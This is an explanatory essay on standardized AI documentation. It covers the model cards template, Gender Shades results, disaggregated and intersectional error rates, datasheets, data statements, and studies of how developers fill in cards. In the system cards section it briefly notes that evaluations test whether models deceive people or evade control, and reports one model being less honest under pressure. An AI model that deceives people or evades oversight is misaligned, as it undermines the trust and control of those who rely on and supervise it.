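# Model Cards (2019) and the AI ethics case for standardized documentation

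## The problem the authors wanted documentation to solve

A model card is a short document that a developer releases with a machine learning model. It describes the model's intended uses, its measured performance across groups of people and conditions, and its limits. A team based mostly at Google proposed the format in October 2018. That same year, two other teams proposed companion documents for the data behind such models. A datasheet contains answers to set questions about why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others should use it. A data statement records whose language is in a dataset, who labelled it and in what setting. The people behind these proposals worked in what is now called AI ethics. Some of them had measured commercial systems that worked well for some people and badly for others, and the documentation for those systems did not warn buyers.

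### Datasets, models and evaluations

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build software that recognises smiles, a programmer gathers a dataset of photographs, each labelled as smiling or not smiling, instead of writing rules for what a smile looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting program, called a trained model, can label new photographs. Companies often sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends in a photograph over the internet and gets back an answer, without seeing the model or the data used to train it.

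Developers evaluate a model by running it on labelled examples that were not used in training and counting the mistakes. They often report the result as a single figure, such as 95% accuracy, which is an average over everyone in the test set. If a group makes up 5% of the test photographs, a model can fail on every member of that group and still score 95%, provided it gets everyone else right. Disaggregated evaluation reveals such failures by reporting performance separately for each group or condition.

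### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) supplied the evidence that both the datasheets and model cards papers later cited. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research. They tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each product labels a photograph of a face "female" or "male".

Existing test sets were of little use for the purpose because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one (IJB-A, a US government benchmark) and 86.2% of another (Adience). Gender Shades therefore introduced a new set, made from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries were chosen for the share of women in their parliaments and for the spread of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face its final label on the six-point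 Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the paper counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. It evaluated the products in April and May 2017. The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is in effect the share of a group's faces that the product mislabelled.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
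| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first column would learn that Microsoft's product erred on about one face in sixteen, but not that it erred on one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The overall figure also depends on the make-up of the test set. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the parliamentarians but only 4.4% of IJB-A. With the same four group error rates, Microsoft's overall error on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people would have been about 2.2%.

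Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poorer photographs in the African portraits could explain the results by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent in quality and the range of skin types was widest. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They were more cautious about the cause, allowing that skin colour might be a proxy for face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. The study covers three products at one point in time, using well-lit official portraits and only two gender labels. Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on everyday photographs.

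Gender Shades also examined the companies' published documentation. None of the three reported performance on existing benchmarks or said what training data it had used, and this finding leads most directly to model cards. Microsoft's documentation warned that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise".

### Why groups have to be combined

The Face++ row shows why splitting the results by one characteristic at a time is not enough. Split only by skin tone, the product's error rates were 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, which suggests a problem for darker-skinned people in general. Yet darker-skinned men had the lowest error rate of the four groups. Almost all the errors were on women's faces, especially those of darker-skinned women. Intersectional analysis is disaggregated evaluation for combinations of characteristics, such as skin tone and gender.

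The term "intersectionality" comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduces the idea through *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a case Crenshaw made famous. In the paper's account, Emma DeGraffenreid claimed in 1976 that the company's hiring discriminated against Black women. The judges replied that General Motors hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. They overlooked that all the secretaries were white and all the Black factory workers were men.

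*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) describes the case differently, as a dispute over layoffs. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession it laid workers off by seniority, and all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. Five of them sued, arguing that the seniority system perpetuated the earlier exclusion. The court held that there was no past sex discrimination to perpetuate, because the company had been hiring women (white women, as Crenshaw points out) for years before 1964. It dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another race case against the same employer, and refused to let them combine the race and sex claims. So Mitchell and colleagues are wrong that Black women had "no chance" of a job at General Motors, but the case still supports their argument. An employer can pass a check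 for sex discrimination and have its record on race examined separately, and a harm particular to Black women may appear in neither inquiry.

Crenshaw argued that the experience of Black women is more than racism and sexism added together, and that law and politics would need rethinking to take account of it, which is a broader claim than a rule for presenting test results. Her article also describes a problem that also arises in software testing. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* the court let a Black woman use only statistics about Black women, and that sample was too small to prove anything. The groups in a test set shrink each time an evaluator combines another characteristic, and a high error rate in a group of a dozen people may be chance.

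### The proposals and their authors

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) released the first working draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* on 28 March 2018, a month after *Gender Shades* appeared. Five of the seven authors, including Gebru, were at Microsoft Research, and the group also had ties to Georgia Tech, the University of Maryland and the AI Now Institute. They concentrated on data but wrote that somebody needed to do the same for models, in what they called a "datasheet for models".

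*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) covers only software that handles human language. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Batya Friedman, in the Information School, were both at the University of Washington. They began giving talks on the idea in November 2017, before the datasheets draft existed, then submitted the paper in May 2018 and published it that December.

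The model cards preprint followed in October 2018, and the authors presented the paper in Atlanta at FAT\*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held on 29–31 January 2019. Eight of the nine authors listed Google addresses, including Margaret Mitchell, the first author, and Gebru, who had by then left Microsoft. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto.

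Gebru is the only person who co-wrote both the datasheets draft and the model cards paper, and the data statements paper shares no author with either. But the three groups had looser ties. Mitchell, Bender and the datasheets author Hanna Wallach had helped edit the proceedings of a 2017 workshop on ethics in language processing. The datasheets authors thanked Mitchell and Buolamwini for their comments, and the model cards authors thanked Buolamwini too.

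Others were working on the same problem. In May 2018, *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018), a project from the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, presented a prototype that partly automates the display of standard facts and statistics about a table of data. In August, IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed that suppliers document a whole AI service. It pointed out that a service may combine many models and that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. It also noted that model cards appeared after *FactSheets* was first posted, so the Google team was not the first to propose documentation for something other than data.

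### Two accounts of motive

Gebru's reasons go back to her earlier career as a circuit designer. In an interview for The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she recalled that she would consult a component's datasheet before using the component in a system. In AI, she said, "there is no information on what testing or auditing you did". She described model cards as the follow-up to datasheets, written with Mitchell, her former co-lead at Google. Her recollection is probably accurate, because although the interview took place four years after the 2018 draft, that draft already makes the comparison with electronics at length.

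Mitchell's account focuses more on workplace incentives. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) dated her own worries to 2015. She had given a system pictures of an oil storage terminal explosion that wounded dozens of people, and it commented on how great it was. She joined Google in 2016 and later started its Ethical AI team, hiring Gebru as co-lead. She testified that promotions and raises at the company pushed staff to "launch" as much as possible, and that forethought about consequences was hard to fit in. She concluded that responsible practices might fare better if they were launches themselves. A company can launch a model card, and filling one in properly requires thinking about intended use and comparing results across groups.

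None of this is in the 2018 paper. It is one participant's recollection, given after she had left the company. If it is right, model cards were partly a way to work within Google's incentives without changing them.

### The ethical argument

Mitchell and colleagues begin with the harm caused by systematic errors that researchers had found in commercial software for face detection, criminal justice and flagging toxic comments. They write that these errors came to light only after the software was in use and the people it failed reported what had happened to them. Buolamwini's work began when face recognition products did not detect her face. Holland and colleagues, describing the same sequence from the developer's side, write that fixing a finished model is expensive and comes too late for anyone it has already harmed. The cases are real, but a list of public failures leaves out the faults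 that developers caught before release, so it cannot show how often earlier testing worked.

People choosing a model also had no good way to judge whether it suited the job, and the evidence for this is fairly direct. Buolamwini and Gebru had found the product documentation nearly empty. Academic papers were not always better. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two language-processing conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language studied, which always appeared to be English. Bender and Friedman also invented a scenario to show the possible consequences. A hospital in Abuja adopts an American system that monitors Twitter for signs of disease outbreaks. One component, trained only on carefully edited British and American English, discards most local tweets as "not English", and doctors end up ordering unnecessary tests. Gebru and colleagues thought such mismatches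 would become more pressing as companies gave ready-made models and tools to people with little training in the field.

The rest of the argument consists of predictions about what people will do once documentation exists, and Mitchell and colleagues tested none of them. They wrote two sample cards but did not study how different readers interpret and use a card, which they left to future work.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" predicts that a common format will let buyers compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. A common format alone is not enough, because error rates are comparable only if they come from the same or similar test data. The authors concede that test sets suitable for disaggregated evaluation were "not yet common".

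They also expect the duty to report to change what developers do. A developer who has to fill in error rates by group must first measure them, and may then find a fault while it is still easy to fix. In an anonymous online survey by Holland and colleagues, only 47% of respondents said they analysed their data in some form before building a model, and 74% said their organisations had no explicit best practices for doing so. But a developer can also leave the field blank, or report only the groups on which the model does well. What developers do probably depends on who is checking.

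The last prediction concerns people on whom others use a model, such as job applicants or defendants. Mitchell and colleagues list them among a card's readers and suggest that they could use its contents "to pursue remedies". Bender and Friedman make a similar point about due process, which in the United States entitles a person whom the government has deprived of liberty or property to understand and challenge the decision. They point out that this is hard to do when an automated system of unknown origin helped make it. I think this is the weakest part of the argument. A card can help only someone who knows that a model played a part in the decision, and it reports error rates for groups, which do not establish that the model was wrong about a particular person.

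Bender and Friedman were more explicit about how much of this was conjecture. They wrote that their field expects a proposal to come with an evaluation, but that the effects of data statements, good or bad, would emerge only through practice. Instead of an experiment, they described imagined futures. In one that goes badly, a professional association requires data statements for publication, and the number of papers from under-represented regions drops abruptly.

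## What a model card contains and how it works

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a one- to two-page card with nine sections, each containing prompts for the developer to answer. They focused mainly on models that process images of people or human language, but they thought the format would suit any trained model.

### The nine parts

The card opens with a model details section, which lists who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and an address for questions. Readers can use the developer's name to look for conflicts of interest and the version to check whether a reported bug affects the model.

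The intended use section lists the tasks and users the developer had in mind. For example, a plant recogniser might be meant for the whole world or only for the Pacific Northwest. The section also lists out-of-scope uses, which people might easily try but should not. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from warning labels on food and toys.

The third part, factors, covers the groups, instruments and environments that might make the model work better or worse. Groups are people who share one or more characteristics, such as age or skin type. Instruments are the devices that capture the input, since a face detector may do worse with one camera lens than with another. Environments are the conditions of use, such as low light or humid air, which can both make face detection less accurate. The developer lists the factors that are likely to matter, then the ones it tested, and explains any difference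 between the two lists. For example, skin type matters for face detection, but a developer may have no test photographs labeled by skin type. For race and gender, Model Cards recommends using labels that people chose for themselves, or stating clearly that someone else judged by appearance.

In the metrics section, the developer explains which performance measures it chose, why, and how it estimated their uncertainty. Many models output a score between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a decision threshold above which the score counts as a yes. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so the card should state the threshold and the reason for it.

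Under evaluation data, the developer explains why it chose its test datasets and how it processed them. Mitchell and colleagues want the test data to include hard cases, and they want some of the datasets to be public so that outsiders can use them too. For a model that will serve a workplace where people are much alike, they suggest testing it on that population and also on people outside it, such as children and older people. Developers may use artificial examples where real ones are hard to find. The sixth part, training data, should ideally be just as detailed, because readers who know what is missing from the training examples can better guess where the model will fail.

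In the quantitative analyses section, the developer reports the model's results broken down by each factor (disaggregated evaluation) and by combinations of factors (intersectional analysis), with confidence intervals where possible.

The prompts for ethical considerations cover sensitive data, uses that affect health or safety, possible harms and who would suffer them, and what the developer did to reduce them. A developer that cannot estimate the size of a harm should record that it considered the harm and that the size is unknown. *Model Cards* accepts that this exercise may not produce a solution but treats it as worthwhile. The last part, caveats and recommendations, covers any remaining concerns, such as a group missing from the test data.

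### Four error rates and a worked example

Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting four error rates for models that sort things into classes. Suppose a developer tests a smile detector. A true positive (TP) is a smiling face that the detector labels as smiling, and a false negative (FN) is a smiling face that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an unsmiling face that it labels as smiling, and a true negative (TN) is an unsmiling face that it labels correctly.

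The following numbers are invented. The developer has 1,000 photographs of people in group A and 200 of people in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 460 | 54 |
| False negatives | 40 | 6 |
| False positives | 30 | 9 |
| True negatives | 470 | 131 |
| Accuracy: (TP + TN) / all photographs | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| False negative rate: FN / (FN + TP) | 8.0% | 10.0% |
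| False discovery rate: FP / (FP + TP) | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| False omission rate: FN / (FN + TN) | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Accuracy is almost the same for the two groups. But when the detector labels someone as smiling, it is wrong one time in seven for group B and about one time in sixteen for group A. A card that reported only accuracy by group would not show this difference.

The rates divide the detector's errors by different totals. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the detector labelled as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labelled as unsmiling. The false discovery rate is the share of faces labelled as smiling that were actually unsmiling, and the false omission rate is the share of faces labelled as unsmiling that were actually smiling.

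Several definitions of fairness require one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Equality of opportunity requires equal false negative rates, and equality of odds requires equal false positive rates as well. A separate standard, usually called predictive parity, requires equal false discovery rates. The invented detector comes close to equality of odds but is far from predictive parity.

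Most of that gap arises because half the people in group A's photographs are smiling, but only 30% of those in group B's are. If the detector had exactly group A's false positive and false negative rates on group B's photographs, its false discovery rate there would still be about 13%, because there would be fewer real smiles for each false one. When smiles are more common in one group than in another, no detector that finds some smiles and makes some false positives can satisfy both standards exactly. Somebody has to decide which errors matter more, and people will disagree. In Mitchell and colleagues' example of surveillance, the people running the system may want few misses, while the people being watched may want few false alarms. They advise developers to report all four rates and explain which ones they prioritised.

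Group B's figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 63 positive labels. A rough 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This gives about 4% to 8% for group A and 6% to 23% for group B. The same approximation gives a range of about −1 to +17 percentage points for the difference between the groups, so the test narrowly fails to rule out that the detector is equally reliable for both. With ten times as many photographs of group B and the same proportions, group B's interval would narrow to about 12% to 17%, and the difference would be clear.

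### The two sample cards

Mitchell and colleagues filled in the template for two real models. One was a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto trained and tested on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. Its intended uses included adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing photographs to blind people. The card warns against using it to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling.

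The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, meaning that an unusually large share of the detector's "smiling" labels for them were wrong. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" concludes that the detector might not suit a diverse audience and that extra training on pictures of older men might help. But the invented example shows that a high false discovery rate can arise partly because a group smiles less often in the test photographs. A reader would need the share of smiling faces in each group to tell whether that happened here.

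This card also shows how far a conscientious developer may fall short of the template. Its list of relevant factors includes race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity, but the authors tested only age and gender, because no public dataset of smiles had the other labels. They acknowledged omitting race and skin type, which *Gender Shades* had made hard to ignore. The training and test photographs came from the same collection, so the card offers little evidence of how the model performs on ordinary people's snapshots. The section on ethical considerations is two sentences long and states that the faces belong to public figures and that the authors inferred nothing new about them.

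The other card covers the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service from the Google unit Jigsaw that scores how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. Jigsaw meant it to help human moderators, and the card rules out fully automated moderation. Such classifiers can learn to treat the names of frequently attacked groups as signs of toxicity, because those names often appear in abusive comments. The card reports a test for this that puts different identity terms into the same template sentences, so each term appears in both toxic and harmless comments. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5, which Jigsaw had trained with techniques to reduce the problem, performed much more evenly across terms. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses this contrast to argue for a new card with every release.

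This comparison used pinned AUC. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. To find the pinned AUC for "gay", an evaluator mixes comments containing the word with an equal number drawn from the whole test set, then calculates the AUC of the mixture. If harmless comments containing "gay" score as high as toxic comments in general, the pinned AUC falls.

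Two months after the conference, the team that had invented pinned AUC published a critique of it, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). Lucy Vasserman co-wrote both the critique and the model cards paper. The critique showed that pinned AUC depends on the balance of toxic and harmless comments in the test set. When the team deleted half of the harmless comments containing "gay" from the template test set, version 1's pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed. Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons between toxic and harmless comments, and the weights depend on how many comments of each kind there are. Deleting those harmless comments gave less weight to the comparison in which version 1 did worst.

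The sample card's conclusion probably still holds, because the original template set has equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for every term. On that set, Borkan and colleagues found that pinned AUC rose between version 1 and version 6 from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay", from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian". The critique is a bigger problem for the model cards paper's general suggestion to use pinned AUC for other models that output scores. Real comments are rarely this balanced, so a developer who followed the suggestion could have overstated or understated a bias.

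*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), by much of the same team, recommended replacing the single measure with five. Three are AUCs for separate comparisons, such as harmless comments about a group against toxic comments about everyone else. A low value in that comparison predicts false positives for the group. The other two measure whether a group's comments tend to score higher or lower than other comments with the same label. Borkan and colleagues also described a pattern that all five miss, in which a group's scores have the same average as other comments' scores but are more spread out.

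### What the template lets developers leave out

Mitchell and colleagues described their list of sections as not exhaustive and allowed developers to adapt it to the model and its readers. A company does not have to reveal proprietary training techniques in the model details section. If it cannot share its training data, it may give only basic facts, such as how the examples are distributed across groups. The Perspective card, for example, describes the training data as proprietary and adds only that the comments came from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times* and that crowd workers labeled them for toxicity.

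These allowances made it easier for companies to publish cards, but they also left the developer in charge of nearly everything a reader would want to check. The developer chooses the groups, metrics, threshold and test data, and runs the test. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges this and doubts that standardization could soon prevent misleading cards. The card also isn't meant to settle whether to release a model. The paper assumes that a careful review has already found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks.

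### How developers fill in their cards

Most of the evidence on how developers used the template comes from Hugging Face, a website where they share models. The site labels each model's introductory text file "Model Card" and, at the time of the earlier studies, did not check its contents. Counts of model cards there therefore mostly show how many models have some text attached.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords that indicate each section, and found a training section in 74.3%, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. The evaluations tended to give figures for the whole test set, a practice that model cards were meant to change. Among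 the 100 most downloaded models, 47% of the cards had an evaluation section.

Liang and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on whether cards affect users. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. For the other 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as for the comparison models. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the larger batch. This is weak evidence that cards attract users, and download counts don't measure whether those users chose more suitable models.

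Keyword searches cannot distinguish a thorough section from an empty one. In a smaller study that involved closer reading, *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues turned the 2019 template into 22 yes-or-no questions and checked 132 documents by hand, including 30 that were not presented as model cards and served as a baseline. Of the 132 documents, 32% listed out-of-scope uses and 35% included some discussion of ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with ethical problems, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support what they wrote. Even a weak statement could count as a yes. In its ethics section, for example, one company stated that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model, which does not establish that the model works equally well for everyone.

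A more recent study found fuller cards, though its sample and method differ too much from those of the earlier studies to establish a trend. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards in December 2025, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. The study also casts doubt on the hope that a common format would let buyers compare models. These cards and the documents for five leading companies' models used 947 different section names, with usage information alone appearing under 97.

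Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models against a weighted list of disclosures. A few large developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most scored below 60%. These scores measure how complete the documentation is, not whether it is accurate. They also reflect the researchers' priorities, since disclosures about safety tests and severe risks, such as help with weapons, carry 45% of the weight.

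*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. These are general-purpose models that anyone can download and adapt. Of the 500, 498 had a card. The researchers found words related to safety in 376 cards (75.2% of the 500 models), but often in general warnings with no account of any test. Words related to harmful bias appeared in 183 cards, fewer than words related to information security (288) or to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (256). Only 106 cards referred to an acceptable use policy.

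Chae and colleagues found that how much governance documentation a model had depended on who developed it, and had no meaningful relationship to its downloads. The finding that the top 100 models in 2022 had better cards does not necessarily contradict this, because that earlier comparison was with every card on the site, including those for thousands of obscure models. Among already popular models, user demand does not seem to push developers towards better documentation.

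Nearly every popular model now has something called a model card, but none of these studies counted how many cards contain a disaggregated evaluation. In the nearest available measure, Bhat and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of cards backed up an ethical discussion with measurements. This suggests that disaggregated evaluations are much less common than documents called model cards.

### System cards

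Large AI companies now often publish system cards, which are usually longer than model cards and cover a model or a product built on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model with different safeguards, came out on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. It has chapters on catastrophic risks, hacking ability, harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. A successor came out in November, and the chapter numbers in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), suggest that it has much the same layout.

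The system card is longer partly because people use Claude for almost anything that involves text, while a smile detector has one task and a fixed set of possible errors. But the main concern has also changed. The 2019 template was designed to show which groups of people a model works less well for. Much of the system card covers what the model could help a malicious user do, and whether it might deceive people or evade their control. Tests of political even-handedness, social bias and election integrity take up about seven pages. The card also includes tests in different languages, but it has no chapter on how well the model works for different groups of users.

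Other features have changed less. Anthropic describes its training data in under a page, as a proprietary mix of web text, other datasets and model-generated material, so it still relies on the 2019 allowance for secrecy. It ran most of the tests itself, as the template assumed, and outside groups ran some. It also published unflattering results, including that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

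Google, where most of the 2019 authors worked, still uses the older name, "model card". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) has a section called "Intended Usage and Limitations". For the model's known limitations, it refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash.

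## Datasheets and data statements: documenting the data

A model card includes a section on training data, but a developer who wants to keep the data private can reduce that section to a few basic facts. Datasheets and data statements cover only the data. Many datasets outlast the projects that produced them, and other people use them to train and test models the creators never had in mind. Often only the creators know how they chose the examples, or whether the people in them agreed to take part.

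### The datasheet questions

Gebru and colleagues sort their questions into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. The table shortens their wording.

| Group | Typical questions | When creators answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset? Who paid for it? | No set time |
| Composition | Which groups of people does it identify, and in what proportions? What errors does it contain? | After collecting the data |
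| Collection process | Did the people in it consent? How much did you pay crowd workers? | After collecting the data |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did you keep the raw data? | After finishing these steps |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | No set time |
| Distribution | What licence or export controls apply? | Before sharing it, even inside the organisation |
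| Maintenance | Who will host it? What will happen to older versions? | Before sharing it |

Creators answer the composition and collection questions after gathering the data, but they should read them beforehand, because some omissions are hard to repair. A team that first reads the consent question after copying a million photographs from the web can only answer "no", when it could have asked people earlier. Creators should also read the preprocessing questions before they process the data. Once a team has reduced its texts to word counts, nobody can use them for a task that depends on word order unless the team kept the originals.

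Creators can skip questions that do not apply, and Gebru and colleagues prefer an incomplete datasheet to none. In a version dated January 2020, they added that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

That version includes a completed datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released the dataset in 2007 for work on face recognition. The datasheet's answer to a question about subpopulations is that the original release did not identify any, but crowd workers later labelled the faces for another study. By their labels, 77.5% of the people were male, 83.5% were White and 1.57% were aged 20 or under. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a system can recognise women, Black people or children.

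Other answers in the datasheet are less careful. The one on possible harms reads "There is minimal risk for harm: the data was already public", although nobody had told the people in the photographs about the dataset or asked for their consent. In the next answer, Gebru and colleagues advise against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement, which suggests that the risk was more than minimal. They had not created the dataset and wrote the datasheet from public sources more than a decade after the dataset's release, so they could not change how the photographs were gathered.

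### How the questions changed

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions over about two years. They first tried them on two unusually well-documented datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild and a set of film reviews, and found gaps and repetitions in the questions. They then gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies and helped some teams answer them. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers commented on the 2018 draft, and outside lawyers reviewed the questions.

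The 2018 draft put legal and ethical questions in a separate section at the end. Product teams tended to avoid that section, but were more likely to answer the same questions when they were grouped with others about the same stage of work. Gebru and colleagues therefore dropped the section and moved its questions to the relevant stages, placing those about consent, for example, under the collection process. Their evidence for the new layout comes from observations made while working with the teams, not from a controlled comparison.

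The lawyers prompted another change. In the draft, creators had to state whether their dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Few engineers can answer that, and according to the draft, detailed answers might expose an organisation to legal risk. In the final version, creators instead report facts that a lawyer can use to judge compliance, such as whether they notified people, what the notice said and whether people can withdraw consent.

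The revision also made one question easier to avoid. In the draft, creators of a dataset about people were asked whether it unfairly advantaged or disadvantaged a social group, and what they had done about it. The closest question in the final version is about what later users need to know to avoid treating people unfairly, which creators can answer without judging their own work.

### The data statement schema

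Bender and Friedman designed data statements for collections of speech and writing. Their schema has nine parts:

- **Curation rationale:** which texts the creators chose, and why.
- **Language variety:** a standard code plus a description, such as English as people speak it in Palo Alto, California.
- **Speaker demographic:** the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the people who produced the language, how many there were, and whether any had a speech disorder. Writers count as speakers.
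- **Annotator demographic:** similar details about the people who labelled the data, and their relevant training.
- **Speech situation:** the time, place and intended audience, and whether the language was spoken or written, spontaneous or edited.
- **Text characteristics:** genre and topic.
- **Recording quality:** for audio and video.
- **Other:** anything else of relevance.
- **Provenance appendix:** the data statements of any older datasets from which the creators built this one.

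The demographic parts rest on findings from linguistics. People's pronunciation, grammar and word choice vary with their age, class and region, so software that learns from one group's language may fail on another's. Annotators' backgrounds also affect how they judge what they read, including whether a remark is an insult.

The long form of a data statement belongs in the paper that introduces a dataset and in the documentation of any system built with it. Researchers who later use the dataset include a short form of 60 to 100 words that points to the long one. Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes no more than two to three hours once the information has been collected. They based this on two examples they wrote with help from the datasets' creators, one of whom was Friedman, so newcomers would probably need longer. Collecting the information can take even longer,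 especially if a project needs ethics board approval to ask people about themselves. Because detailed demographics can identify individuals in a small group, Bender and Friedman suggest asking for permission to publish them and giving ranges instead of exact values.

### Nineteen thousand tweets

One of the two examples describes about 19,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy collected to study automatic hate speech detection. They searched Twitter for contentious terms, some of which came from members of feminist Facebook groups, and added tweets by people who used those terms often. Crowd workers and 16 experts labelled the tweets.

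The long form contains several warnings for anyone training a moderation system on these tweets. About 23% of them were reactions to an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, which was also a main topic of the sexist tweets. The racist tweets were mostly about Islam. A system that learned from them might recognise abuse of Muslims and of female television contestants but miss racism against Black people. The experts had been chosen for their understanding of intersectional feminism, but 15 of the 16 were not native speakers of English, and most were Danish, so they may have misread some Australian slang. The statement offers only guesses, labelled as such, about the age and ethnicity of the people who wrote the tweets.

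Bender and Friedman's short form mentions neither the cooking show nor Islam, though at 71 words it had room for both. A researcher who read only the short form would learn that the tweets were in English and contained a lot of hate speech, but not which kinds. Most readers would see this version, because it is meant to appear in every paper that uses the dataset.

### How missing documentation could cause a failure

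Bender and Friedman invent a case in which one undocumented component makes a system fail. An American university hospital builds DiseaseAlert, which looks for signs of outbreaks in local tweets, and it works well in the Upper Midwest. With the developers' help, a hospital in Abuja installs the system and switches it to tweets from Abuja. But the system first discards tweets that are not in English, using a component from another supplier. That supplier trained the component on edited American and British English, so it rejects most of the local tweets before the system can check them for signs of disease. The developers are puzzled because their system still works at home, and they find the cause only after a long investigation.

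If each component had come with a data statement, the hospital's IT staff could have compared the training text with their own tweets and asked for a different component. This would have required the supplier to write the statement, the developers to pass it on and the IT staff to see why it mattered. Running the component on a hundred local tweets would have exposed the same fault without documentation, but a data statement would have given the staff a reason to run that test.

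Bender and Friedman also cite a real system for judging whether reviews were favourable, which rated Mexican restaurants below others with similar star ratings. The system represented words as numbers derived from general web text, where "Mexican" often appears near negative words. They write that knowing where the text came from was key to finding the cause.

### Later versions of the data statement

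The 2018 schema was a proposal that its authors had tried on two datasets. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes how they made it usable for other researchers. In May 2020, they held a three-day online workshop for 38 practitioners from 16 countries, most of whom brought datasets to document. Just over half of the 29 datasets contained varieties of English, and the rest covered languages such as Yoruba, Basque and Javanese. Participants wrote data statements, reviewed one another's and discussed what had been difficult.

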